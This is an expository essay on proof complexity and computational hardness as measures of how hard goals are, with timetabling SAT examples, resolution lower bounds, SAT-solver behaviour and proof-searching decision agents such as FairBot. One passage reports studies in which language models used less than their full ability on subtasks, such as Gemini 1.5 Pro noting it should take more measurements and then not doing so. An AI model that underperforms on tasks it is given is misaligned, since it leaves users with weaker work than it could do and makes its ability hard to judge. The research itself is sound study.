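# Proof complexity and computational hardness as measures of how hard an agent's goals are to pursue

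## What it means for a goal to be hard

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much time, memory or other resources it takes to solve a problem. Proof complexity, a neighbouring field, studies how long the proof of a given statement has to be. Both developed around mathematical problems, but researchers have since used their ideas to describe how hard a task, decision or goal is for whoever takes it on. A goal here is a condition on outcomes, together with a way to tell whether an outcome meets it. Examples include winning a game of chess and drawing up a timetable that breaks no rules.

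The two main questions are whether a goal's difficulty can be measured independently of the person or machine pursuing it, and whether that measurement would predict success. The measures come mostly from theoretical computer science, while the evidence on whether they predict success comes from psychology and tests of AI systems.

Psychologists have long measured difficulty with item response theory, the statistical theory behind many standardised tests. It gives every question a difficulty $b$ and every test taker an ability $\theta$. In the version set out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), the probability of a right answer is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and $a$ sets how steep it is. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. But the classical method estimates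 $b$ from the results of a population of test takers, so a question's difficulty depends on who sat the test. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* builds on a newer method, in which a language model uses a written rubric to rate each question's demands from its text. Complexity theory suggests a third method, deriving difficulty from the logical structure of the problem.

### A timetable as a formula

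Calling a goal "hard" can mean that it is hard to find a plan that meets it, check a proposed plan, prove that no plan exists, or carry a plan out. A small timetable is enough to show how these four tasks differ.

A workshop has three jobs, A, B and C, and a machine with three time slots. Each job needs its own slot. The materials for A arrive late, so A cannot run in slot 1. The customer collects C early, so C cannot run in slot 3.

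Translating this into logic takes nine true-or-false variables, one for each pairing of job and slot. A1 is true if job A runs in slot 1, and so on. Each rule becomes a clause, which is a list of conditions, at least one of which must hold. "Job A gets a slot" becomes (A1 or A2 or A3). "Slot 1 does not hold both A and B" becomes (not A1 or not B1). Three clauses ensure that every job gets a slot, nine prevent two jobs from sharing a slot, and two more, (not A1) and (not C3), express the special restrictions. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause in such a formula hold.

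*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents formulas of this kind as restaurant orders, with one clause for each diner's likes and dislikes. It distinguishes a decision version of the problem, which requires only a yes or no, from a search version, which requires a choice that satisfies the formula.

For the workshop, one choice that satisfies the formula makes A3, B1 and C2 true and the other six variables false. Anyone can confirm this by checking the 14 clauses. The choice is a certificate, a short piece of evidence that the formula can be satisfied, however long it took to find. Finding one takes more work. Of the 512 ways to set the nine variables, only three satisfy the formula, so a planner who filled in values at random would need about 171 tries on average.

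The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, using an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can confirm fairly quickly that 43 × 37 is 1,591. Far fewer can quickly name the prime factors of 1,591, although the two answers contain the same information.

### One job too many

Adding a fourth job, D, that can run at any time increases the formula to 12 variables and 24 clauses. None of its 4,096 combinations satisfies it, so there is no certificate of the earlier kind to show a doubtful customer. A failed random search is also only weak evidence that no timetable works. In the three-job workshop, where three timetables work, a planner who made 171 random tries would still have more than a one-in-three chance of missing them all.

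One way to prove that four jobs can't fit into three slots is to go through every combination and point to a clause that it breaks. This is tedious with four jobs and infeasible with eleven jobs and ten slots, which allow about $10^{33}$ combinations. The other way is to count. Each slot takes at most one job, so three slots take at most three of the four jobs. This argument fits in a sentence and works at any size, but it depends on the idea of number, which appears in none of the clauses.

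By the pigeonhole principle, 1,001 pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes. According to Aaronson, the SAT-solving programs of his day would try placements for an exponential number of steps if given this problem. Proof complexity explains why for large classes of algorithms, including those that reason only by resolution, a simple way of combining clauses. How hard it is to prove that a goal is impossible therefore depends on which kinds of argument the prover can use.

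The formula leaves out what can go wrong when a plan is carried out. If each of the three jobs independently has a 90% chance of finishing within its slot, a valid timetable still fails about 27% of the time.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested planning and execution separately in a simulated world of toy blocks. One task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. The researchers scored how well each language model could think of arrangements, evaluate them, pick the best and build a requested one. They then gave the models the full task, with a 20% chance that any action would be replaced by a random one. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, built requested towers almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but did no better than the other models on the full task. Knowing which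 parts of a task a system can do is therefore not enough to predict how well it will do the whole task.

### Instances, families and typical cases

The three-job workshop is an instance, or one concrete case. Complexity theory measures the hardness of a family, which is an infinite set of instances, by how fast the work of solving an instance grows with its size $n$. The theory is of little use for a single instance, because a program that stores the answer "A3, B1, C2" solves it at once.

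The class P contains the families that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP contains the families in which every "yes" instance has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Brute-force search typically takes exponential time, such as $2^n$ steps. Aaronson compares the difference between polynomial and exponential time to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

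SAT is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. In *P Versus NP*, Richard Karp recounts how Stephen Cook's 1971 result about satisfiability led to Karp's own 1972 paper, whose technique has shown thousands of practical problems to be NP-complete. Whether an efficient algorithm exists for any NP-complete problem is the P versus NP question, which was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation*. Most specialists expect that no such algorithm exists. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P and NP differ at 96%.

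The same instance can belong to both an easy family and a hard one. If the only rules are that jobs cannot share a slot and that certain jobs cannot go in certain slots, timetabling is a matching problem, which is in P. If the workshop also bans some jobs from running straight after others, the family includes the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network exactly once, which is NP-complete. Our three-job timetable belongs to both families, so we have to specify which one we mean before we can describe its difficulty in terms of P and NP.

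These classes describe the hardest instances of each size, and typical instances can be much easier. The standard illustration is random 3-SAT, in which every clause has three conditions drawn at random. Hazra and colleagues plot how long MiniSAT, a widely used solver, takes as the number of clauses per variable rises. With few clauses, the formula can almost always be satisfied, and with very many, it is almost always contradictory. The solver finishes quickly in both cases. The running time peaks in between, near 4.27 clauses per variable, where a formula is about as likely to be satisfiable as not. All these formulas belong to the same NP-complete family, so knowing that a problem is NP-complete is not enough to predict which instances will be hard.

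A result from October 2026 changed the worst-case hardness rating of a whole family of problems without making practical instances, such as finding a timetable, any easier. Many theorems in the field had depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes time exponential in $n$ in the worst case. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a method whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$, and OpenAI announced its own refutation at about the same time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, then calculated that OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every combination until the input reaches $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store.

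### Three measures

Three measures recur in attempts to put a number on difficulty.

Proof length is the size of the shortest proof of a statement in a given proof system. It is best suited to measuring how hard it is to prove that a goal is impossible. For example, there is a very short proof, using counting, that the four-job timetable is impossible.

Circuit size is the number of elementary operations in a computation, and circuit depth is the longest chain of them that must run in order. Checking a proposed three-job timetable takes a circuit of 37 operations (28 ANDs and ORs, and nine negations) with a depth of six.

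Search cost is the work a given searcher can expect to do before finding an acceptable solution. The planner who guesses at random needs about 171 tries on average. Another planner, who sees that the jobs must fill the slots in some order, has only six orders to consider. Half of them work, so this planner needs only two random tries on average.

Each of these measures depends partly on assumptions about the agent pursuing the goal. Search cost changes with the searcher, proof length with the permitted rules of inference, and circuit size, to a lesser degree, with the choice of elementary operations. But the measures let us fix those assumptions before anyone attempts the goal.

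Measures from proof complexity and computational hardness are tempting to apply to language models because these models work in steps that an observer can count. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Its chain of thought is the intermediate text it writes before it answers, and a reasoning model is one trained to write long chains of thought. An observer can compare the number of tokens with the size of a circuit or the amount of computation a search takes.

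### Being able and being disposed

A system that can achieve a goal may still not pursue it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but regularly fails to produce the best allocation because it is biased about gender or age. They call such tendencies propensities, as distinct from capabilities. In their model, more capability always helps, but a propensity helps only within a range, since an agent can be too cautious or too reckless for a task. Capabilities and propensities together predicted models' behaviour better than either did alone. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) have since published test materials for 28 propensities, including conscientiousness and need for achievement, because they consider task demands and capabilities insufficient to predict behaviour.

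Everitt and colleagues try to isolate the propensity that matters most here, which they call goal-directedness: the tendency to use one's capabilities for a given goal. Their score compares what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance at full use of its abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

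An agent that built a 16 cm tower would score one half if random stacking gave 14 cm and its full effort would give 18 cm. A weak agent that did its best would score 1. The researchers estimated full ability from the separate subtasks, which assumes that short tasks call for less goal-directedness than long ones.

Most of the models tested, all from early 2025 or before, fell short on this measure. When asked only to find the height of a block with a noisy measuring tool, the models measured it repeatedly, but every one of them measured less when this was a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro took a single reading of each block, wrote that it should probably take more, and continued without doing so. Urging a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap.

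A measure of difficulty bears directly only on an agent's ability, the quantity in the denominator, and not on how much of that ability the agent will use. The block experiments suggest that the two may interact, since the models put less effort into a step when it was part of a larger task.

Impossible goals make the distinction hard to test. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Nothing the mouse does will bring it closer to cheese, so random wandering looks the same as searching. The four-job workshop has the same problem. If performance means producing a valid timetable, then random choice, actual effort and full effort all score zero, and the ratio above becomes zero divided by zero. Psychologists avoid this by measuring persistence instead of success, for instance by timing how long people work on an unsolvable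 anagram. The experimenter already knows that the anagram has no solution, but for a goal outside the laboratory, someone would first have to prove that it is impossible.

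## Proof length as a measure of difficulty

The minimum length of a proof of impossibility depends on what counts as a proof. *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems* (Cook and Reckhow, 1979) gave the definition that the field still uses. A proof system for a set of statements is a function $f$ that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time and whose outputs are exactly the statements in the set. If $f(w) = x$, the string $w$ is a proof of $x$. Every statement in the set therefore has a proof, no other statement has one, and checking a proof is quick. The definition doesn't limit the length of proofs, so a truth table listing all $2^n$ combinations of truth values for $n$ variables counts as one.

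A system is polynomially bounded if every statement in the set has a proof at most polynomially longer than the statement. Satisfiable formulas have such a system, because a choice of truth values that satisfies the formula serves as its proof. For unsatisfiable formulas, Cook and Reckhow showed that such a system exists only if every problem in NP has short certificates for its "no" instances as well as its "yes" instances. They conjectured that none of the conventional systems is polynomially bounded. Beyersdorff (2026), in *Introduction to Proof Complexity*, describes the research programme that followed, in which researchers take one proof system after another and try to find formulas whose shortest proofs grow faster than any polynomial. Doing this for every possible system would prove that P and NP differ.

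### A refutation in eleven lines

Resolution, the system that matters most for SAT solvers, has a single rule, which derives the clause (B or C) from the clauses (B or x) and (C or not x). The rule is valid because B must hold if x is false and C must hold if x is true. A refutation applies this rule until it reaches the empty clause, which cannot hold because it contains no conditions. The length of a refutation is the number of clauses in it, including those taken from the formula. A formula has a resolution refutation exactly when it is unsatisfiable.

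Beyersdorff's example is a triangle whose corners must be red or blue, with no two corners the same colour. (Fitting three jobs into two slots is the same problem.) The variable x1 is true if corner 1 is red, and likewise for x2 and x3.

| Line | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 or x2 | corners 1 and 2 are not both blue |
| 2 | not x2 or not x3 | corners 2 and 3 are not both red |
| 3 | x1 or x3 | corners 1 and 3 are not both blue |
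| 4 | not x1 or not x2 | corners 1 and 2 are not both red |
| 5 | x2 or x3 | corners 2 and 3 are not both blue |
| 6 | not x1 or not x3 | corners 1 and 3 are not both red |
| 7 | x1 or not x3 | lines 1 and 2 |
| 8 | x1 | lines 3 and 7 |
| 9 | not x1 or x3 | lines 4 and 5 |
| 10 | not x1 | lines 6 and 9 |
| 11 | empty clause | lines 8 and 10 |

The refutation has length 11, and no refutation is shorter. Dropping any of the first six clauses would make the formula satisfiable, so every refutation needs all six, and merging six clauses into one takes at least five steps.

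*Automating Resolution is NP-Hard* (Atserias and Müller, 2019) describes a brute-force refutation that works for any unsatisfiable formula with $n$ variables. It amounts to trying every combination of values and has length $2^{n+1} - 1$, which is 15 lines for the triangle and 8,191 for the four-job timetable. Proof complexity is the study of which formulas have no refutation much shorter than this.

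### Pigeons and parities

The four-job timetable, without its two special restrictions, is the smallest interesting member of the pigeonhole family. The formula for $n$ holes encodes the statement that $n+1$ pigeons each have a hole and no two share one. Haken (1985) proved in *The intractability of resolution* that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest resolution refutations for this family. The modern form of the result gives a lower bound of $2^{cn}$ lines for some constant $c > 0$.

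To a person, fitting two hundred pigeons into ten holes is at least as obviously impossible as fitting eleven, but the extra pigeons don't make the formulas easy for resolution. *Resolution proofs of generalized pigeonhole principles* (Buss and Turán, 1988) extended the exponential bound to cases such as twice as many pigeons as holes. *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) surveys later work, which found that the formulas stay hard for any number of pigeons.

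According to Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, Grigori Tseitin's formulas are the main alternative to the pigeonhole formulas as a standard hard example. They describe a network of points joined by links, with each point marked odd or even. The task is to select links so that every odd point touches an odd number of them and every even point an even number. This is impossible if the number of odd points is odd, because adding up the selected links at every point counts each link twice, so the total must be even.

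The shape of the network determines how hard this is to prove by resolution. In a ladder, a proof can combine the conditions from one end to the other, and the result at each stage involves only the few links between the finished part and the rest. This keeps the clauses short and the proof polynomial. An expander has no such bottleneck, because any group containing between a third and two thirds of the points has many links to the others, in proportion to the size of the network. Alasdair Urquhart proved in 1987 that Tseitin formulas on expanders need exponentially long resolution refutations. A complete account of which networks give hard formulas was still missing when *Hardness of Random Reordered Encodings of Parity for Resolution and CDCL* (2024) appeared.

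### Why short proofs can be made narrow

The usual way to prove such lower bounds is to look at the width of a refutation, meaning the number of conditions in its longest clause. Suppose a formula has $n$ variables and clauses of at most $k$ conditions, and every refutation of it has width at least $w$. Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson proved in 2001 that the length $S$ of its shortest refutation satisfies

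$$S \ge \exp\left(c\,\frac{(w-k)^2}{n}\right)$$

for some constant $c > 0$. If the necessary width grows in proportion to $n$, the length grows exponentially.

The argument in Beyersdorff's lecture starts with a short refutation, whose long clauses are called "fat". Each fat clause contains so many conditions that some condition must appear in a sizeable fraction of the fat clauses. Setting that condition to true satisfies those clauses, and they drop out of the refutation. Repeating this soon removes every fat clause, and it takes fewer rounds if there were fewer to begin with. Each round also leaves the case where the chosen condition is false, but that case has one fewer variable and can be handled the same way. Combining the two cases adds little to the width. So if a short refutation exists, a fairly narrow one does too, and if every refutation is wide, every refutation must be long.

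It remains to show that every refutation of a Tseitin formula on an expander contains a wide clause. Each clause can be measured by the smallest number of points whose conditions together imply it. This number is one for an original clause and rises to the total number of points for the empty clause. A resolution step produces a clause whose number is at most the sum of its parents' numbers, so the number cannot jump from below a third of the points to above two thirds. Some clause is therefore implied by a smallest group containing between a third and two thirds of the points. That clause must contain the variable for every link leaving the group, since otherwise changing the missing link would repair a violated condition without affecting the clause. An expander has many such links, so the clause is wide.

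Width is an imperfect stand-in for length. *Narrow Proofs May Be Maximally Long* (2014) notes that the narrow refutation may be exponentially longer than the short one it came from. Some formulas encoding the claim that a finite ordering has no smallest element also require wide clauses but have refutations only about as long as the formula.

### Other systems, shorter proofs

Haken's bound applies to resolution, but the pigeonhole formulas have short proofs in several other systems. One is cutting planes, which replaces clauses with inequalities between whole numbers. If no two of jobs A, B and C can share a slot, then $A + B \le 1$, $B + C \le 1$ and $A + C \le 1$. Adding these gives $2A + 2B + 2C \le 3$. Halving and rounding down gives $A + B + C \le 1$, so the slot holds at most one of the three jobs. Adding such inequalities for every slot reproduces the counting argument, and the proof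 has polynomial size.

Cook and Reckhow found a different shortcut. Suppose $n$ jobs fit into $n-1$ slots. Remove the last job and the last slot, and if another job was using that slot, move it to the one the removed job had. Now $n-1$ jobs fit into $n-2$ slots, and repeating this eventually puts two jobs into one slot. The proof defines each new timetable in terms of the previous one. Frege systems are the textbook kind of logic, in which a line can be any formula, and writing these definitions out in full in such a system triples their length at every round. If the system allows abbreviations, the proof takes only about $n^5$ symbols. Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that even without abbreviations, Frege systems have polynomial-size proofs that the jobs don't fit.

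Changing the representation can help actual programs too. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2017), in *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving*, translated pigeonhole formulas into an optimisation problem called maximum satisfiability. Solvers for that problem then efficiently solved formulas that ordinary SAT solvers could not.

The logician Kurt Gödel announced in 1936 that moving to a stronger logical system for arithmetic can shorten the proofs of infinitely many theorems by more than any computable function chosen in advance. *Long and short proofs* (Calude and Staiger, 2022) discusses a sentence that shows how this can happen: "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic with fewer than $N$ symbols." Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If those axioms are consistent, the sentence is true, so any proof of it from them has at least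 $N$ symbols. One such proof checks every shorter string and finds that none of them works. If $N$ is above $10^{80}$, roughly the number of particles of ordinary matter in the universe, nobody could write that proof out. But if we add an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent, a proof of modest length is enough, because a Peano arithmetic proof with fewer than $N$ symbols would make the sentence false, and Peano arithmetic would then contradict itself.

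A theorem with a long proof is not necessarily deep, either. Calude and Staiger describe a result by Juris Hartmanis that there are infinite sets of "trivially true" statements whose proofs are as long as those of the hardest theorems in the system, even though a dedicated program can recognise the statements with limited memory.

### Finding a proof that exists

A short proof may take far more work to find than to read. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Gödel asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of length $n$. Cook and Reckhow point out that if P equals NP, some algorithm can do this for set theory in time polynomial in $n$. Calude and Staiger add that a polynomial-time algorithm may still be too slow to use.

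Atserias and Müller proved that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can find resolution refutations in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the length of its shortest refutation. They convert any 3-SAT formula $F$ into a formula $G$ whose clauses encode, roughly, the statement that $F$ has a resolution refutation of a certain length.

If $F$ is satisfiable, this claim is false and has a short refutation. One can follow values that satisfy $F$ through the supposed refutation of $F$. They must make some condition in every line true, but the last line is empty. If $F$ is unsatisfiable, refuting $G$ would mean proving that $F$ has no refutation of that length, and such lower bounds are hard to prove. This suggests that $G$ has no short refutation, but Atserias and Müller could not prove it for the simplest version of $G$, so they used a more elaborate one. Its shortest refutation is polynomial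 in the size of $G$ when $F$ is satisfiable, but when $F$ is unsatisfiable, $G$ has no refutation shorter than an exponential in nearly the square root of its size. An algorithm that quickly found near-shortest refutations would therefore solve 3-SAT, since one could run it on $G$ and see whether it finished in time.

An earlier result by Mertz and colleagues relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the algorithms of October 2026 refuted. Atserias and Müller assume only that P and NP differ, so their theorem is unaffected.

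The size-width relation helps somewhat with the search. A short refutation guarantees a fairly narrow one, so an algorithm can find a refutation by deriving every clause up to the necessary width. If a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables has a refutation of length $s$, this takes $n^{O(\sqrt{n \log s})}$ steps. For large formulas with short refutations, that is far fewer than $2^n$ but still vastly more than $s$.

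### What solver conflicts measure

Most modern SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL. On the triangle formula, a CDCL solver might start by guessing that corner 1 is red. Lines 4 and 6 then force corners 2 and 3 to be blue, which violates line 5. This violation is called a conflict. To avoid repeating it, the solver resolves line 5 with line 6, resolves the result with line 4, and adds the resulting clause, "not x1", to the formula. Corner 1 must now be blue, so lines 1 and 3 force the other two corners to be red, which violates line 2. Because this second conflict doesn't depend on a guess, the solver reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

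The run has two conflicts, and writing out the resolution steps behind them gives an 11-line refutation, as short as the one in the table. The same translation works for any unsatisfiable formula. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning* (2011) proves that the shortest resolution refutation is at most $n$ times as long as any clause-learning proof. Lower bounds for resolution therefore limit basic CDCL solvers too, however they choose their guesses.

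The converse is much weaker. According to *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023), a formula with $n$ variables and a resolution refutation of length $L$ has a CDCL proof of at most about $n^4L$ steps. With 60 variables, $n^4$ is about 13 million. Buss and Nordström explain that such simulations also assume a solver that always makes the right guesses and never deletes a learned clause. Real solvers choose by rules of thumb and delete most learned clauses. By Atserias and Müller's theorem, any efficient rule for choosing will fail on some formulas with short refutations, unless P equals NP. *Clause-Learning Algorithms with Many Restarts and Bounded-Width Resolution* (2014) drops the assumption of perfect guesses, but guarantees efficiency only for formulas that have narrow refutations.

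A conflict count thus records how one program performed, and it can be far larger than the shortest proof would require. It can still reflect differences that the theory predicts. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) generated Tseitin formulas on ladders and on random networks that are very likely to be expanders, with nearly the same number of clauses per variable. At about 60 variables, the solver Glucose had a median of 117 conflicts on the ladder formulas and 5,550 on the random-network formulas. The random-network formulas were also harder for five other solvers, though their counts were on different scales. For pigeonhole formulas, the number of conflicts rose from 7 with four pigeons and three holes to 7,100 with eight pigeons and seven holes.

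### From a family to a single goal

A lower bound on proof length can be too small to show that a particular instance is hard. Beyersdorff's proof of the size-width relation gives an explicit constant, $c = 1/8$. Suppose the width required for a refutation exceeds the width of the original clauses by a fifth of the number of variables. The relation then implies that a refutation has at least $e^{50}$ lines, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, when there are 10,000 variables, but only at least two lines when there are 100.

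A formula's proof length also depends on the proof system. Cook and Reckhow's definition allows us to extend resolution with a rule that recognises pigeonhole formulas and accepts them as unsatisfiable, which gives each one a one-line proof. The resolution lower bound becomes informative when we know how the agent reasons. It applies to a scheduling system that relies on a basic CDCL solver, but not to a planner who can count.

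These theorems are of little use when a goal is achievable. Buss and Nordström note that it is very hard to rule out a solver going straight to a satisfying choice of values, whatever the formula looks like. They also stress that size alone predicts difficulty poorly, since solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables, while some formulas with a few hundred are too hard for all of them. Theory does not yet explain well why the large industrial formulas are so manageable.

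Proof length also depends on how much memory the prover has. Buss and Nordström describe formulas of size $n$ that a prover with enough memory can refute in length proportional to $n$. If the prover can keep fewer than roughly $n/\log n$ clauses in memory, every refutation is exponentially long. Two agents using the same rules can therefore face very different tasks if one has less memory.

All these bounds apply to agents that must produce a proof, or do work that amounts to one. An agent that only has to say whether a goal is possible may recognise a familiar pattern or guess. Verma asked language models only for a verdict on these formulas, so a model could answer correctly without constructing a refutation.

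## Agents that decide by searching for proofs

Some decision theorists study idealised agents that act only on what they can prove. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes one as a short algorithm. It receives a description of its environment and its own program, a list of actions, and a list of outcomes ranked from best to worst. For each outcome, starting with the best, it goes through the actions and checks whether Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". It takes the first action for which a proof exists.

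In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the agent plays against an exact copy of itself. It first looks for a way to get 3 and finds none, because the copies always make the same choice. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so it cooperates. An agent that treated its opponent's choice as fixed would defect, since defecting would get it 1 more whatever the opponent does.

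No computer can run this algorithm in general, because it has to determine whether a proof of any length exists. Limiting the search to proofs of at most $k$ characters makes the algorithm computable. The smallest $k$ at which the agent finds the proof it needs is then a direct measure of how hard the decision is.

### Two agents waiting for each other

*Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies FairBot_k, an agent that reads its opponent's source code and searches for a proof of at most $k$ characters that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against a program that always cooperates, the proof is very short, so a small $k$ is enough. If the proof system proves only true statements, there is no proof that a defecting program will cooperate, so FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector.

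Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other once $k$ is large enough. This is not obvious, because each copy needs a proof that the other will cooperate, so it seems that both will search up to the limit, find nothing and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

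The reason is a version of Löb's theorem. The original theorem states that if PA proves "if $p$ is provable, then $p$ is true", then PA proves $p$. For two FairBots with no limit on their search, let $p$ be the statement that both cooperate. Their code makes them cooperate if $p$ is provable, and PA proves this. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $p$, so they cooperate.

Critch's bounded version has to keep track of lengths. Let $p(k)$ be the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy. The proof constructs a sentence $\psi(k)$ that refers to itself:

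> If this sentence has a proof of at most $g(k)$ characters, then $p(k)$ is true.

Here $g(k)$ is a length that grows faster than $\log k$ but much more slowly than $k$. Suppose $\psi(k)$ has a proof within $g(k)$ characters. A somewhat longer proof can show that this short proof exists, and combining the two proves $p(k)$. For large $k$, the result still fits within $k$ characters, so FairBot_k finds a proof and cooperates. So if $\psi(k)$ has a short enough proof, $p(k)$ is true. This is what $\psi(k)$ states, so we have proved $\psi(k)$ for all large $k$ at once. Applying this general proof to a particular $k$ adds only about $\log k$ characters, the space needed to write the number down. For large enough $k$, the total is below $g(k)$, so $\psi(k)$ has a short enough proof and $p(k)$ is true.

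The theorem covers any search limit $f(k)$ that outgrows $\mathcal{E}(c \log k)$ for every constant $c$. Here $\mathcal{E}(n)$ is the number of characters the system needs to prove that a statement has an $n$-character proof, when it does have one. Critch expects $\mathcal{E}(n)$ to be roughly proportional to $n$ in practical theorem provers, in which case the limit only has to outgrow every constant multiple of $\log k$. FairBot_k's limit is $k$ itself, which grows far faster than $\log k$. For example, when $k$ is $10^{100}$, its base-2 logarithm is only about 332.

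This condition doesn't specify how large $k$ has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific agents in a weak proof system and tabulating the smallest $k$ at which they cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have used the proof checker Lean to verify results about such agents. Where an outcome depends on an unsolved question about proof length, they state that dependence in their theorem.

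The size of $k$ matters because the model limits the length of a proof but not the work of finding it. An exhaustive search would be impossible even for values of $k$ much smaller than those Critch uses as illustrations.

Critch extends the result to pairs of agents with different code. The result requires each agent to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and its search limit must grow with the length of the other's code. Earlier programs of this kind cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to the code made them defect.

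### Can short proofs identify real consequences?

To compare its options, an agent has to consider actions it will not take. If the agent is a deterministic program, "the agent takes action $a$" is false for every action but one, and a false statement implies anything. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always chooses Low, which is worth 1, over Med, worth 2, and High, worth 3. Suppose their algorithm looks for this program's best action and considers Med before High. PA can prove that the program never chooses Med, so it can also prove that choosing Med leads to 3, and the algorithm therefore recommends Med.

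The algorithm avoids this error when it analyses itself. If PA could prove that the agent won't take some action, it could also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then take either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that PA proves will lead to the best outcome.

Scott Garrabrant conjectured that proof length can distinguish real consequences from spurious ones. On his proposal, $\psi$ is a real consequence of $\varphi$ if the shortest proof of "$\varphi$ implies $\psi$" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "$\varphi$ implies not $\psi$". For example, there is a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would make P equal to NP. If P and NP differ, no such algorithm exists, so its existence would also vacuously imply that they differ, but the proof of this implication is likely to be much longer. Garrabrant deliberately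 left terms such as "much shorter" undefined. Other researchers doubted the idea but at first could not find a good counterexample.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* supplies one. It defines a universe U, which determines the payoff, and an agent A:

```
def U():
    if A() == 1:
        return 10 if consistent(PA) else 0
    return 5

def A():
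    if provable(PA, "A() == 1 implies U() == 10"):
        return 1
    return 2
```

No program can test whether PA is consistent, so these are mathematical definitions and not programs that could be run. If PA is consistent, action 1 should yield 10 and action 2 should yield 5. But the agent takes action 2, because PA cannot prove that action 1 yields 10. Such a proof would in effect prove PA's consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

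However, PA can prove that action 1 leads to a payoff of 0. Suppose that the agent takes action 1 and that PA is consistent. The agent takes action 1 only if its search succeeds, so PA must prove that action 1 leads to a payoff of 10. PA can also prove that the search succeeded, and hence that the agent takes action 1. PA therefore proves that the payoff is 10. Since the payoff is 10 only if PA is consistent, PA also proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption. So if the agent takes action 1, PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0.

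PA has no proof that action 1 would yield anything other than 0, so the conjecture wrongly implies that 0 is the real consequence. The error comes from reasoning backwards, from the action to the successful proof search that must have caused it. When we ask what would happen if the agent took action 1, we normally mean to change the action but not its causes.

If the agent searches only proofs of up to $n$ characters, both proofs exist. The misleading proof that action 1 yields 0 is only about $\log n$ characters long. PA can also prove that action 1 yields 10, by running the agent, seeing that it takes action 2 and using the fact that a false statement implies anything. But this proof must be longer than $n$ characters, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The shorter proof is therefore the one that gives the wrong answer, and the difference in length grows with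 $n$.

### Ratios of proof lengths

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* replaces the simple comparison with a ratio. Let $d_S(\varphi)$ be the length of the shortest proof of $\varphi$ from a set of axioms $S$. The value of $\varphi$ is

$$\nu_S(\varphi) = \frac{d_S(\neg\varphi)}{d_S(\neg\varphi) + d_S(\varphi)}$$

If the shortest proof of a statement has 100 characters and the shortest proof of its negation has 9,900, the value is 0.99. This works even when $S$ is inconsistent and proves everything.

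For the universe above, the revised method adds to PA the axioms that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. Together they lead to a contradiction, but not immediately. A payoff of 10 follows directly from the definition of U, whereas proving a payoff of 0 requires proving Gödel's theorem. The value of "the payoff is 10" is therefore close to 1, as intended. However, a commenter pointed out that the contradiction is much easier to find if Gödel's theorem is already an axiom, so the result depends on what the reasoner already knows.

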